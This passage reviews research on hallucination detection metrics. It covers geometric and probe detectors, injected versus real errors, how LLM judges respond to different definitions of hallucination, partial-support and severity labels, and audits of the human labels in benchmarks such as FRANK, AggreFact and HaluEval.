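Geometric hallucination metrics look for signs of hallucination in the numbers a model computes while processing a text. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) tested three such metrics on Llama 3.1 8B in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*

At each layer, the model represents a text of m tokens as m vectors. Let λ₁ to λ_m be the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between them. Two of the statistics are

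$$\text{hidden score}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\lambda_i,\qquad \text{matrix entropy}=-\sum_{i=1}^{m}q_i\log q_i,\quad q_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j}$$

The hidden score and matrix entropy both measure how spread out the vectors are. The hidden score reflects the volume they span, and matrix entropy reflects how evenly they spread across directions. The third statistic, the attention score, measures how much each token attends to itself.

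Yeats and colleagues wrote simple answers to questions about multiplication, the years of historical events, and how often a word occurs in a list. They then altered one property at a time and had the model read the result. The table gives the AUC for detecting the most severe version of each alteration.

| Alteration | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, mathematics | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
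| Wrong answer, history | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Wrong answer, counting | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Wrong answer, all subjects | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Hedged answer, all subjects | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Answer to another question, all subjects | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Incoherent answer, all subjects | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Unfinished answer, all subjects | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The best statistic for mathematics had an AUC of 0.92, but the best for counting had only 0.65. These figures are somewhat optimistic because each comes from whichever of the model's 32 layers worked best. When the subjects were mixed, the statistics detected wrong answers little better than chance, because they varied more between subjects than between right and wrong answers.

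The statistics also responded to different things. An AUC of 0.03 means the hidden score separated incoherent answers from the rest almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction. A detector that flags high hidden scores would catch irrelevant answers and pass nearly all the incoherent ones. However, the researchers made each answer incoherent by repeating it several times with different numbers, so the statistics may have responded to the repetition.

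Yeats and colleagues reduced the differences between subjects by comparing each answer with versions altered by adding or subtracting 1, 2 or 5. They recalculated the statistic for each version and measured how far the original stood out. For small errors across all subjects, this raised the hidden score's AUC from 0.56 to 0.96. The method suits short numerical answers, but it is less obvious how to produce comparable alternatives for a paragraph of text.

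Other detectors use a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal states. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, report an AUC of 0.952 for a simple probe on matched pairs of correct and hallucinated texts. When they removed the average difference between the two groups from the internal states, detection fell to chance. The probe therefore relied on that difference, which could reflect either falsehood or how the researchers built the pairs. They limit their claims to paired examples.

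Ordinary test data also does not show what a probe has learned to detect. *Grounding Probes* (2026) points out that when the same annotation rules govern training and test labels, a probe may have learned those rules instead of whether the source supports the text. Some errors may also leave no useful signal. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varied the strength of misleading associations in the models' training data and found that the models made confident, consistent errors that the usual detectors, including probes, missed.

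### Injected errors and real ones

All these experiments use artificial texts. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) explains that inserting errors deliberately is appealing because natural hallucinations are infrequent, unpredictable and expensive to label, whereas researchers know exactly where they put artificial ones. However, a metric that detects artificial errors may miss real ones.

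In an early study, *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) ran both tests. They first inserted up to three errors into human-written summaries by swapping names or pronouns, negating verbs or replacing adjectives with their opposites, and correlated the number of errors with each metric's average score. They then did a similar analysis of individual summaries that a fine-tuned T5 model had written and people had checked for errors. The table shows the results for XSum. A good metric should have a negative correlation, because its score should fall as errors increase.

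| Metric | Inserted name and pronoun errors | Other inserted errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEQA | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.04 |
| BERTScore | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.17 |
| SummaQA (question answering, F1) | −0.99 | −1.00 | −0.12 |
| ROUGE-2 | −0.97 | −1.00 | −0.10 |
| ROUGE-1 | −1.00 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

FEQA looked perfect on inserted errors but had no useful correlation with real ones. ROUGE-1 failed on real errors and on inserted errors that did not involve names. On those inserted errors, its score rose as the summaries got worse. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that inserted errors are good for exposing weak metrics, but researchers still need human labels to confirm that a metric works.

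The difference between the results for inserted and real errors is smaller than it looks. Each correlation for inserted errors uses only three points, the average scores for one, two and three errors, so any steady decline gives a figure close to −1. BERTScore's average fell by only about 0.3 points on a 100-point scale. The correlations for real errors use scores for 250 individual summaries, which are much noisier than averages. The human labels were noisy too. In a check on 30 summaries, agreement among three annotators was only 0.32 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa.

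Other evidence suggests that artificial errors can mislead. The detector that Chen and colleagues tested was nearly perfect on prompted hallucinations but much weaker on natural ones. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, notes that artificial data reflects the procedure that created it. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) reports that Guerreiro and colleagues argued in 2023 that artificial errors in machine translation are fundamentally different from real hallucinations.

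Researchers can make artificial errors more realistic. For *C2-Faith* (2026), a language model replaced one step in a correct chain of reasoning with a plausible but illogical one. The replaced step was never near the start or end of the chain, so judges could not find it by its position. All three judges in the study caught 79.8% of these errors. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024) defends tests with artificial errors because developers of a new system rarely have enough natural ones.

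There is also some evidence that training on artificial errors can help detect real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained a detector on false statements inserted into peer reviews of scientific papers, then tested it on 1,161 real reviews in which people had found 20 hallucinations. The detector caught all 20, but it also flagged 22.1% of the reviews without a hallucination. Because of these roughly 250 false alarms, only about 7% of its flags were correct.

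## Experiments on mismatched definitions of hallucination

A metric can detect exactly the errors it was designed to detect and still disagree with annotators who define hallucination differently. The clearest evidence comes from Valjakka and colleagues, who kept the answers and human labels fixed and changed an LLM judge's prompt, including its definition of hallucination. On one set of answers, this raised the judge's agreement with the human labels from a kappa of 0.02 to 0.62.

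### Two criteria for one answer

Many tests of hallucination detectors use short factual questions, each with a reference answer of a few words. Let R be the reference and c a claim in the model's answer. R ⊨ c means that the reference supports the claim, and R ⊨ ¬c means that it contradicts the claim. An answer is unfaithful if the reference fails to support any one of its claims:

$$y_{\text{faith}}=1\ \text{ if for some claim } c:\ R\not\models c$$

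It is factually wrong only if a claim contradicts the reference, or is specific (a date, name or number, for example) and false:

$$y_{\text{fact}}=1\ \text{ if for some claim } c:\ R\models\neg c\ \text{ or }\ (c \text{ is specific and false})$$

One question in the study asks for J. D. Salinger's most famous novel, and the reference is "The Catcher in the Rye". A model gave that title and added that the book came out in 1951. The answer is unfaithful because the reference does not include the date, but it is not factually wrong, since the date is correct. The table compares this answer with some invented alternatives.

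| Answer | Unfaithful? | Factually wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| The Catcher in the Rye | No | No |
| The Catcher in the Rye, published in 1951 | Yes | No |
| The Catcher in the Rye, published in 1961 | Yes | Yes |
| Franny and Zooey | Yes | Yes |
| I am not sure | No | No |

If the reference is correct, every factually wrong answer is also unfaithful, so a judge that applied the faithfulness criterion perfectly would catch every factual error. If the human labels recorded factual correctness, the judge would disagree with them only when it flagged an answer for adding true information that isn't in the reference.

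This mismatch could affect many published results. Valjakka and colleagues examined how five earlier papers on hallucination detectors labelled short answers. Four measured the answer's similarity to the reference, mostly with ROUGE-L, and the fifth used GPT-4 to judge whether the two meant the same thing. None of these rules checks whether an added detail is true.

### The same judges with two prompts

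The researchers drew 300 questions, about 100 each from TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answered every question, giving 900 answers. One annotator labelled all the answers for factual correctness, starting from the reference answer and consulting sources such as Wikipedia when it didn't settle a claim. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of these answers, and the kappa between the two annotators was 0.81.

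The faithfulness prompt told judges to flag any claim that the reference did not support, without using outside knowledge. The factual-correctness prompt told them to flag only contradictions and specific false details, and to accept true information that was missing from the reference. The table shows each judge's kappa with the main annotator, first under the faithfulness prompt and then under the factual-correctness prompt.

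| Judge | Llama's answers | Gemma's answers | Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 → 0.78 | 0.24 → 0.77 | 0.02 → 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.50 → 0.77 | 0.19 → 0.63 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.54 → 0.66 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.39 → 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 → 0.76 | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.46 → 0.62 | 0.38 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 → 0.48 | 0.38 → 0.61 | 0.21 → 0.43 |
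| Llama-3-8B | 0.37 → 0.30 | 0.23 → 0.47 | 0.28 → 0.22 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 raised 381 false alarms and missed only four hallucinations, almost exactly as expected from the definitions. It flagged 297 of Mistral's 300 answers, so its kappa on those answers was close to zero. With the factual-correctness prompt, it raised 76 false alarms and missed 47 hallucinations.

Claude Opus 4.7 changed little because it raised only 84 false alarms even with the faithfulness prompt. It seems to have accepted many true additions that it should have flagged under that prompt, though the researchers did not establish why. Its higher kappa therefore doesn't show that it follows a definition better than GPT-5.4 does. If the annotators had labelled faithfulness, GPT-5.4 might have agreed with them more because it applied the prompt literally, but nobody collected such labels.

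The factual-correctness prompt didn't help every judge. With this prompt, Llama-3-8B missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations in Mistral's answers. All seven judges had passed a check of six simple cases, so Llama could follow the rule in principle. But applying it to real answers requires determining whether an added detail is true, and a small model may not have enough factual information to do that.

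Valjakka and colleagues also tested a large entailment model, with the reference as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis. At the usual threshold of 0.5, its kappas were between 0.02 and 0.06, because it flagged 468 of the 499 answers that the annotator had accepted. A similar model was among the best metrics in *TRUE*, where the premise was usually a longer text, but a reference of a few words rarely entails a full sentence with extra details. Lowering the threshold to 0.01, the best value for these labels, raised kappa to between 0.22 and 0.40.

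ROUGE-L had kappas of 0.35 to 0.47 when its thresholds were chosen on separate answers. It missed 195 hallucinations and raised 63 false alarms. Because ROUGE-L gives long answers low scores even when they are correct, the best thresholds were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the 0.3 or 0.5 used in earlier papers. With thresholds this low, a wrong answer can pass by sharing a word or two with a longer reference.

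### Separating the definition from the prompt's structure

Besides using a different definition, the factual-correctness prompt was longer than the other prompt and included a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions leading to a label. To find out which difference mattered, the researchers wrote two more prompts, so that each definition had a short version and a decision-tree version. GPT-5-mini then labelled all 900 answers with each of the four prompts.

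| Definition | Kappa, short prompt | Kappa, decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Factual correctness | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Changing the definition from faithfulness to factual correctness altered about a third of the labels and raised kappa by 0.31 with the short prompts and 0.43 with the decision trees. Under the factual-correctness definition, adding a decision tree altered only 4% of the labels and made little difference to kappa. Under the faithfulness definition, adding a decision tree lowered kappa, as false alarms rose from 266 to 317. The decision tree may have made the judge apply the mismatched definition more strictly.

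Another experiment tested whether true additions were causing the false alarms. GPT-5.6 Sol shortened 140 answers that both annotators had accepted, deleting everything except the part that answered the question. It could not add or reword anything. For example, an answer about the River Yarra kept the statement that the river flows through Melbourne and lost the remark that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria. People checked the results and rejected two, leaving 138 pairs of original and shortened answers.

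With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 52.9% of the original answers and 23.2% of the shortened ones. Forty-five answers changed from flagged to accepted, and four changed the other way. This is strong evidence that added detail causes many of the false alarms. Length itself may explain part of the drop, because the average answer shrank from 48 words to 16, and judges agreed with the annotator more on short answers even with the factual-correctness prompt.

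### How far these results apply

The factual-correctness prompt closely follows the instructions given to the annotators, so its better agreement with them is unsurprising. The experiment shows that most of the judges could apply the annotators' definition, but it doesn't show that this definition is better. A developer checking summaries or answers based on retrieved documents may well want to flag everything the source doesn't support.

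The kappas also depend heavily on one person's labels. The annotators could use AI fact-checking tools, though not as the only basis for a label, and this may have brought their labels closer to the LLM judges'. The researchers didn't record how often annotators looked beyond the reference.

The answers came from small models, and 258 of the 900 were cut off mid-sentence by a length limit, which lowered agreement considerably. With the factual-correctness prompt, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 had kappas of 0.79 to 0.81 with the main annotator on complete answers, but 0.53 to 0.58 on truncated ones. The second annotator, who labelled a smaller set, had kappas of 0.83 and 0.75 with the main annotator. On complete answers, the best judges therefore agreed with the main annotator nearly as well as another person did.

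Disagreement rose with length among the complete answers too. The same three judges disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of those with 96 or more. A correct definition may therefore not be enough to ensure agreement on the much longer answers people often request from current models.

Short references probably make the mismatch unusually large, because they leave out almost every true detail a model might add. The two criteria should diverge less often when the source is a full article. For example, few of the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues labelled were unfaithful but true.

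### Partial support

Annotators and metrics can also use the same definition of support but different sets of labels. *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which a model states that Macquarie Island is the most humid place in Australia and lies in the Southern Ocean off Tasmania. The cited page supports the statement about humidity but not the location. A person can label this "partial support", but a yes-or-no metric can only label it supported or unsupported.

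The researchers tested seven metrics on 12,681 pairs of statements and citations from AI search engines. Annotators had labelled 6,616 pairs as full support, 1,445 as partial support and 4,620 as no support. The table shows how well five of the metrics separated full from partial support, full from no support, and partial from no support, measured by AUC.

| Metric | Full or none | Full or partial | Partial or none |
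|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (T5-11B) | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| BERTScore | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| AlignScore | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| BARTScore | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| SummaC, trained version | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.63 |

Every metric was best at separating full support from no support. Some of the drop in the other columns is unsurprising, since neighbouring categories are harder to tell apart on any scale. But the differences between metrics suggest that they also score partial support differently. For an entailment model, a partly supported statement is not entailed, much like an unsupported one, and the T5 model was weakest at telling those two apart. BERTScore measures similarity to the source, which may be high even when a statement is only partly supported, and it was less accurate at separating partial support from full support.

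An entailment probability of 0.5 means the model is unsure whether the source supports the whole statement, not that the source supports half of it. Correlating such probabilities with labels of 0, 1 and 2 therefore compares the model's confidence with the degree of support. The T5 model separated the extremes with an AUC of 0.93, but its Spearman correlation with the three-level labels was only 0.41.

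One weakness of the study is that some passages may have the wrong label. Most cited pages were too long for the metrics, so Zhang and colleagues split them into passages of up to 150 words and used the evidence that annotators had highlighted to decide which passages were supportive.

An LLM judge can disagree with people even when both use the same three labels. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with trained human assessors on answers from 45 systems. GPT-4o and the assessors gave the same label to 56% of 6,742 sentence-citation pairs, which implies a kappa of about 0.33. At least three quarters of the disagreements involved the "partial" label. GPT-4o used it for 36% of pairs and the assessors for 25%, while the assessors chose "none" nearly twice as often as GPT-4o.

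Merging "partial" and "none" would raise kappa only to about 0.47, so the middle category explains only part of the disagreement. Some of the human labels were also doubtful. When another person reassessed 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessors had disagreed, their label matched GPT-4o's about half the time and the original assessor's about a third of the time. The disagreements mattered less for comparing whole systems, where the Kendall correlation between human and GPT-4o scores was above 0.79.

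Agreement on graded labels can be much higher when the evidence is short. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), the evidence for each clinical claim was a word-for-word quotation. A DeepSeek judge and two annotators rated the support for each claim on a three-level scale. The judge's kappa was 0.86 with one annotator and 0.81 with the other, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.85. The sample had only 70 claim-quotation pairs, and the researchers chose most of them from those the judge had rated fully or partially supported.

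Some scores are hard to tell apart even with a written scale. *AuthTrace* (2026) compared a judge with one annotator on 200 answers marked from 0 to 3 for correctness. Their marks correlated at 0.78, and they disagreed mainly over whether a partly correct answer deserved 1 or 2.

### Errors that matter more than others

Most of the metrics covered so far also give every error the same weight. Suppose two summaries of a product recall each contain ten claims. The first has two minor errors, such as the wrong name for the company's spokesperson, and the second has only one, the wrong model number for the dangerous product. A metric that reports the share of supported claims gives the first 0.8 and the second 0.9, so the summary that could get someone hurt scores higher. If the metric deducted one point for a minor error and five for a critical one, the order would reverse.

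*What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?* (2020) uses three levels of error severity in its human evaluation. Minor errors don't affect how usable the text is, major errors make it less usable, and critical errors stop readers from using it as intended or could harm them. Annotators marked each error's type and the part of the sentence it affected, and a program derived the severity from those two labels. This makes the ratings consistent, but two wrong dates with the same labels would get the same severity even if one was a deadline and the other an anniversary.

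Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues (2024), in *What's under the hood*, asked four graduate students to rate the severity of errors directly. The students looked for eight kinds of error in 175 meeting summaries. For the 35 summaries by one model, they also rated the impact of each kind of error from 1 to 5. Their agreement on impact was high, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83, though they had trained together and met regularly to discuss the labels.

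The automatic metrics reflected these judgements poorly. Correlations with errors were weak to moderate, and in about a third of the combinations of metric and error type, the score was either unaffected by the error or higher when it was present. Some metrics gave higher scores to text with hallucinations. ROUGE penalised omissions but did not distinguish well between high-impact and low-impact errors.

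With 35 summaries, a correlation of 0.3 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.58, so the severity results for any single metric are uncertain. Many of the metrics also compared the summary with a reference instead of the meeting transcript. The study put statements attributed to the wrong person and unsupported conclusions in categories separate from hallucination, while many other studies would count both as hallucinations.

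*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared several ways of scoring hallucinations by models that interpret images. An overall graded score from a judge matched human ratings better than methods that checked claims one by one, and weighting the scores by risk improved the match further. This suggests that people form an overall impression of how bad an answer is, but the advantage of graded scores may not carry over to text without images.

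### What a clearer instruction can fix

A better prompt can help when a capable judge and the annotators have the same information but apply different rules. If most of their disagreements go in the same direction, this may be the cause. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, the judge rejected 10.8% of answers that people had accepted and accepted only 0.9% that people had rejected. The researchers suspect that the judge penalised answers that were consistent with the official answer but less specific. A prompt could state whether such answers should pass.

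Automatic judges and human annotators can also differ on what counts as exaggeration. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), of 102 sampled claims, GPT-5.2 flagged 12 that one annotator had considered supported. The paper attributes this to GPT-5.2's stricter use of the category "overstated". Examples of acceptable and unacceptable exaggeration might improve agreement.

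ROUGE, BERTScore and ordinary entailment models don't take instructions. A developer can change their thresholds, but Valjakka and colleagues found that even with the best thresholds, these metrics scored well below the stronger LLM judges. Zhang and colleagues recommend training metrics on examples with graded labels. The results for Llama-3-8B suggest that a clearer prompt also can't supply knowledge a model lacks.

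A prompt also cannot recover a distinction that the annotators never recorded. If they label a claim only as "hallucinated", nobody can tell whether they judged it false, or true but missing from the source. One dataset described by Tang and colleagues avoids this by using separate labels for unsupported claims that are true and unsupported claims that are false, so researchers can test a metric against either criterion.

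Researchers use even more precise terms, such as "faithfulness hallucination", in different ways, so adopting those terms is not enough. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, applies this label to answers that misinterpret the question. A metric that checks whether a source document supports an answer could do so very accurately and still disagree with those labels.

Severity is harder to put into a general instruction because it depends on what the reader will do with the text. A prompt writer can tell a judge to treat a wrong deadline as serious, but first has to know that the reader needs the deadline.

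## Audits of the human labels

Many datasets contain wrong human labels, which limit how closely even an accurate metric can agree with them. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) estimates that 6% to 21% of the labels in existing datasets are wrong. If half the texts in a dataset are faithful, and faithful and unfaithful texts are equally likely to be mislabelled, a perfect metric would have a kappa of only 0.88 with 6% wrong labels and 0.58 with 21%. Errors at these rates can't explain the near-zero correlations of some metrics on news summaries, because a perfect metric would still do far better.

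### How often annotators agree

Tang and colleagues list a kappa for six of the nine datasets in AggreFact. These include CLIFF, whose annotators labelled single words, and a 2022 dataset by Cao and colleagues, whose annotators labelled names and other entities.

| Dataset | Annotators | Unit labelled | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS labels | 3 crowd workers | Sentence | 0.34 (XSum), 0.51 (CNN/DM) |
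| CLIFF | 2 experts | Word | 0.35 (XSum), 0.45 (CNN/DM) |
| FRANK | 3 crowd workers | Sentence | 0.53 |
| SummEval | 5 crowd workers, 3 authors | Summary | 0.70 |
| Maynez and colleagues | 3 trained annotators | Span | 0.80 |
| Cao and colleagues | 2 authors, 3 graduate students | Entity | 0.81 |

The two highest figures come from trained annotators and researchers, but CLIFF's experts agreed with each other no better than crowd workers did. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the annotators labelled different units and chose from different sets of labels.

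For FRANK, Pagnoni and colleagues themselves report slightly higher agreement on whether a sentence is factual, with a kappa of 0.58. On average, 91% of annotators agreed with the majority label. Each sentence had three annotators, so they were unanimous on about 73% of sentences and split two to one on the rest.

Some of the datasets contain the same summaries, so Tang and colleagues also compared labels across datasets. They found 100 summaries with conflicting labels, 98 of them between FRANK and the XSum data from Maynez and colleagues, and two between FRANK and SummEval. This count leaves out duplicates whose labels matched, so it isn't an error rate. In both FRANK and the Maynez data, information that isn't in the article counts as an error, so different definitions don't obviously explain the conflicts. Tang and colleagues relabelled all 100 summaries themselves.

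### Crowd workers and experts

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, tested how many crowd workers it takes to match expert labels. Two annotators from their lab labelled the 140 sentences of 50 summaries and merged their answers into a single set of expert labels. The researchers then collected 14 crowd labels for each sentence and combined them with a statistical model that gives reliable workers more weight. Pagnoni and colleagues quote a kappa of 0.65 between three of these workers and the experts. Agreement rose to 0.74 with nine workers and then levelled off.

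Random mistakes would have kept cancelling out as more workers were added, so the plateau suggests that workers shared some mistakes or that the experts' labels contained some. Workers also make mistakes when they don't have to search a long article. Falke and colleagues showed crowd workers a single source sentence with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence, and the workers ranked 16% of the 373 pairs wrongly.

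Pagnoni and colleagues got much better agreement for FRANK. The majority vote of three workers agreed with one expert at a kappa of 0.86 on 201 sentences. The researchers credit their detailed list of error types, which makes annotators say exactly what is wrong with a sentence. In a pilot study, ratings of whole summaries had produced lower agreement.

The list may not fully explain FRANK's higher agreement, since its workers also had to score above 85% on a qualification test, and the researchers kept testing them with artificial errors. Also, most of the sentences in Falke and colleagues' study were correct, which tends to lower kappa even when annotators are equally accurate.

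Majority voting can explain why the 0.86 is higher than the kappa of 0.58 between individual workers. If three workers each label 90% of sentences correctly and make independent mistakes, any two of them agree 82% of the time, which is about the rate in FRANK. The majority is then right 97% of the time.

Long sources make labelling harder. For TRIVIA+, whose sources average 9,300 characters, Chen and colleagues trained 18 fluent English speakers in two rounds. Afterwards, individual annotators were still only about 77% accurate. When two of them agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If their mistakes on a yes-or-no question were independent, that figure would be about 92%, so they probably made some of the same mistakes.

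Chen and colleagues therefore collected two to six labels per sentence in the first round, adding annotators whenever the earlier ones disagreed. For the remaining two thirds of the data, they dropped the least accurate annotators and collected three labels per sentence.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much bad labels distort a detector's score by replacing 15% of the final test labels with wrong ones. The plain LLM judge had an F1 of 0.694 on the original labels. Flipping labels at random lowered this to 0.609, while using labels from annotators who had disagreed with the final decision lowered it only to between 0.651 and 0.680. They suggest this drop was smaller because people make mistakes on hard texts, where the detector is often wrong as well, so some of the errors cancel out. Realistic human mistakes may therefore lower a detector's score less than random ones.

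### Do annotators reject a summary for one error?

Most benchmarks use the conjunctive rule, under which one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) argues that annotators don't always follow this rule and often accept a summary if most of it is right.

Suppose a summary has three sentences, one of which is wrong. If a correct sentence scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the minimum score is 0 and the mean is 0.67. A strict annotator would reject the summary, but someone going by an overall impression might accept it.

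A rule that rejects a summary for any wrong sentence is harder for longer summaries to pass. If each of eight sentences has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all eight are right is 0.95⁸, or 66%. An annotator who follows this rule would reject about a third of such summaries, even though only one sentence in 20 is wrong.

Few benchmarks have labels for every sentence, so Zhang and colleagues used LLM judges to supply them. Their test works like this:

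1. An LLM judge labels each sentence of a summary 1 or 0.
2. The researchers calculate the minimum and the mean of these labels.
3. They correlate each with the human label for the whole summary.

With a perfect judge and annotators who follow the rule, the minimum always equals the human label, so its correlation is 1. If every summary has M sentences and each sentence has a probability p of being faithful, the correlation for the mean is

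$$r_{\text{mean}}=\sqrt{\frac{M\,p^{M-1}}{1+p+\dots+p^{M-1}}}$$

The correlation between the mean and the minimum is always below 1. With three sentences and p = 0.8, for example, it is 0.89. So if the mean matches the human labels at least as well as the minimum does, the annotators can't have followed the rule exactly.

Real judges make mistakes, which usually distort the minimum sentence score more than the mean. If a judge wrongly flags one sentence in a faithful eight-sentence summary, the minimum falls from 1 to 0, but the mean falls only to 0.88. A noisy judge could therefore make strict annotators look lenient.

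To deal with this, Zhang and colleagues calculated what share of sentences a judge can get wrong before the test stops working. The limit was 17.5% for AggreFact-CNN, which contains CNN/DM summaries, and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other, which consists mainly of answers from ExpertQA and RAGTruth. For HaluEval's summaries and DiverSumm, a set of mostly longer summaries, they calculated that the test works with any judge that is right more than half the time.

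The table shows the correlations with the benchmark labels for five open models, with the minimum first and the mean second.

| Judge | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
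| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.26 |

The mean did better for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, but for only three of the five on each of the other benchmarks. The margins of error are about 0.01 on HaluEval and 0.06 to 0.10 elsewhere, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

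A small difference doesn't prove that the labels follow the rule. In a simulation of AggreFact-CNN with a perfect judge, the mean was ahead by only 0.03 when 60% of the labels came from averaging.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for individual labelling mistakes. They picked out summaries that the benchmark labelled faithful but in which all five judges flagged at least one sentence. An annotator then checked up to 25 of these per benchmark against the source.

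| Benchmark | Share of accepted summaries with a sentence flagged by all five judges | Flagged sentences that were real errors |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |

One accepted summary said Barcelona were six points clear, but the article said their manager was six games from winning the title. Other errors were less serious. Three of the four DiverSumm examples are leftover page text, such as "This report will be updated as events warrant", which many annotators would reasonably ignore.

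This check can only find errors that annotators missed, not summaries they wrongly rejected, so it can't show whether the labels are too lenient overall.

### HaluEval's summary labels aren't human judgements

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence for averaging, but no annotator judged its summaries. Li, Cheng and colleagues took 10,000 articles with their reference summaries, had ChatGPT write false versions of each summary, and then had it choose the most plausible one. The dataset automatically labels the reference summaries as faithful and ChatGPT's versions as hallucinated.

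People labelled a different part of HaluEval, 5,000 ChatGPT responses to general requests. Three annotators judged each response (kappa 0.81) and found hallucinations in 19.5% of the responses. The abstract describes the whole collection as "generated and human-annotated", which could mislead readers into thinking that people labelled the summaries too. Chen and colleagues' comparison of 24 benchmarks does not mark HaluEval as having human-verified test labels.

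The HaluEval result therefore can't show how annotators behave. A more likely explanation is that ChatGPT's versions often contain several false sentences, while a reference may contain one stray line, such as a link to another story. The minimum is 0 in both cases, so only the mean separates them.

The manual check is still useful as an audit of the references. At least 22 of the 25 summaries checked contained a real error. If that rate holds for all 1,444 flagged references, about 13% of HaluEval's "faithful" summaries contain errors, and a perfect detector would be marked wrong for flagging them.

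### Other explanations for the averaging result

On the two AggreFact sets, judge errors could also account for the result. Zhang and colleagues estimated the error rates from 25 summaries per benchmark. All the estimates are below the limits, but the confidence intervals in their table extend past the limit for all five judges on AggreFact-CNN and for three of the five on AggreFact-Other. This contradicts their statement that the full intervals are below the limits. On AggreFact-CNN, for example, Llama's estimated error rate is 15.9%, with an interval of 7% to 26% and a limit of 17.5%.

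The evidence from AggreFact-Other is especially weak. The program that split the texts into sentences often produced fragments, and the annotator could label only 28 of 61 pieces. Most of the 25 texts had just one usable sentence, so the minimum and the mean were the same. For two of the judges, the maximum score, which accepts a text if any sentence is supported, matched the human labels better than the mean did. Hardly any annotator would use that rule, so those judges were probably flagging too many sentences.

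The prompt may have contributed to this, since it included an instruction for judges to label a sentence "not faithful" when in doubt. An annotator who applies the conjunctive rule but allows reasonable inferences would then appear to be averaging.

Annotators may also miss errors. Suppose they follow the rule strictly but overlook half of all errors, at random. They would accept 50% of summaries with one error, 25% of those with two and 12.5% of those with three. Their labels would then depend on the number of errors, much as if they were averaging, so the test can't distinguish the two explanations.

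Missed errors are the more likely explanation for much of the data, because many annotators never rated whole summaries. Only 399 of the 1,017 AggreFact-CNN labels and 180 of the 563 DiverSumm labels started as such ratings. For most of the rest, annotators marked sentences, words or individual errors, and researchers combined the marks later.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern within single sentences, using two datasets with human labels for each sentence. They split each sentence into about five claims, and the mean claim score beat the minimum in all ten comparisons. However, they also checked ten sentences from each dataset that the labellers had accepted but in which all five judges had flagged a claim. Only four from one dataset and five from the other contained real errors. One sentence cited Resolution 20-0386 instead of 21-0386, a mistake the labellers seem more likely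 to have overlooked than to have weighed against the sentence's correct claims.

The study therefore gives good evidence that accepted texts contain errors, but not that annotators knowingly tolerate them. Either way, a metric that applies the conjunctive rule perfectly will be scored as wrong on some of these texts, and one that averages over sentences may rank higher than it should.

### Rechecking disputed labels

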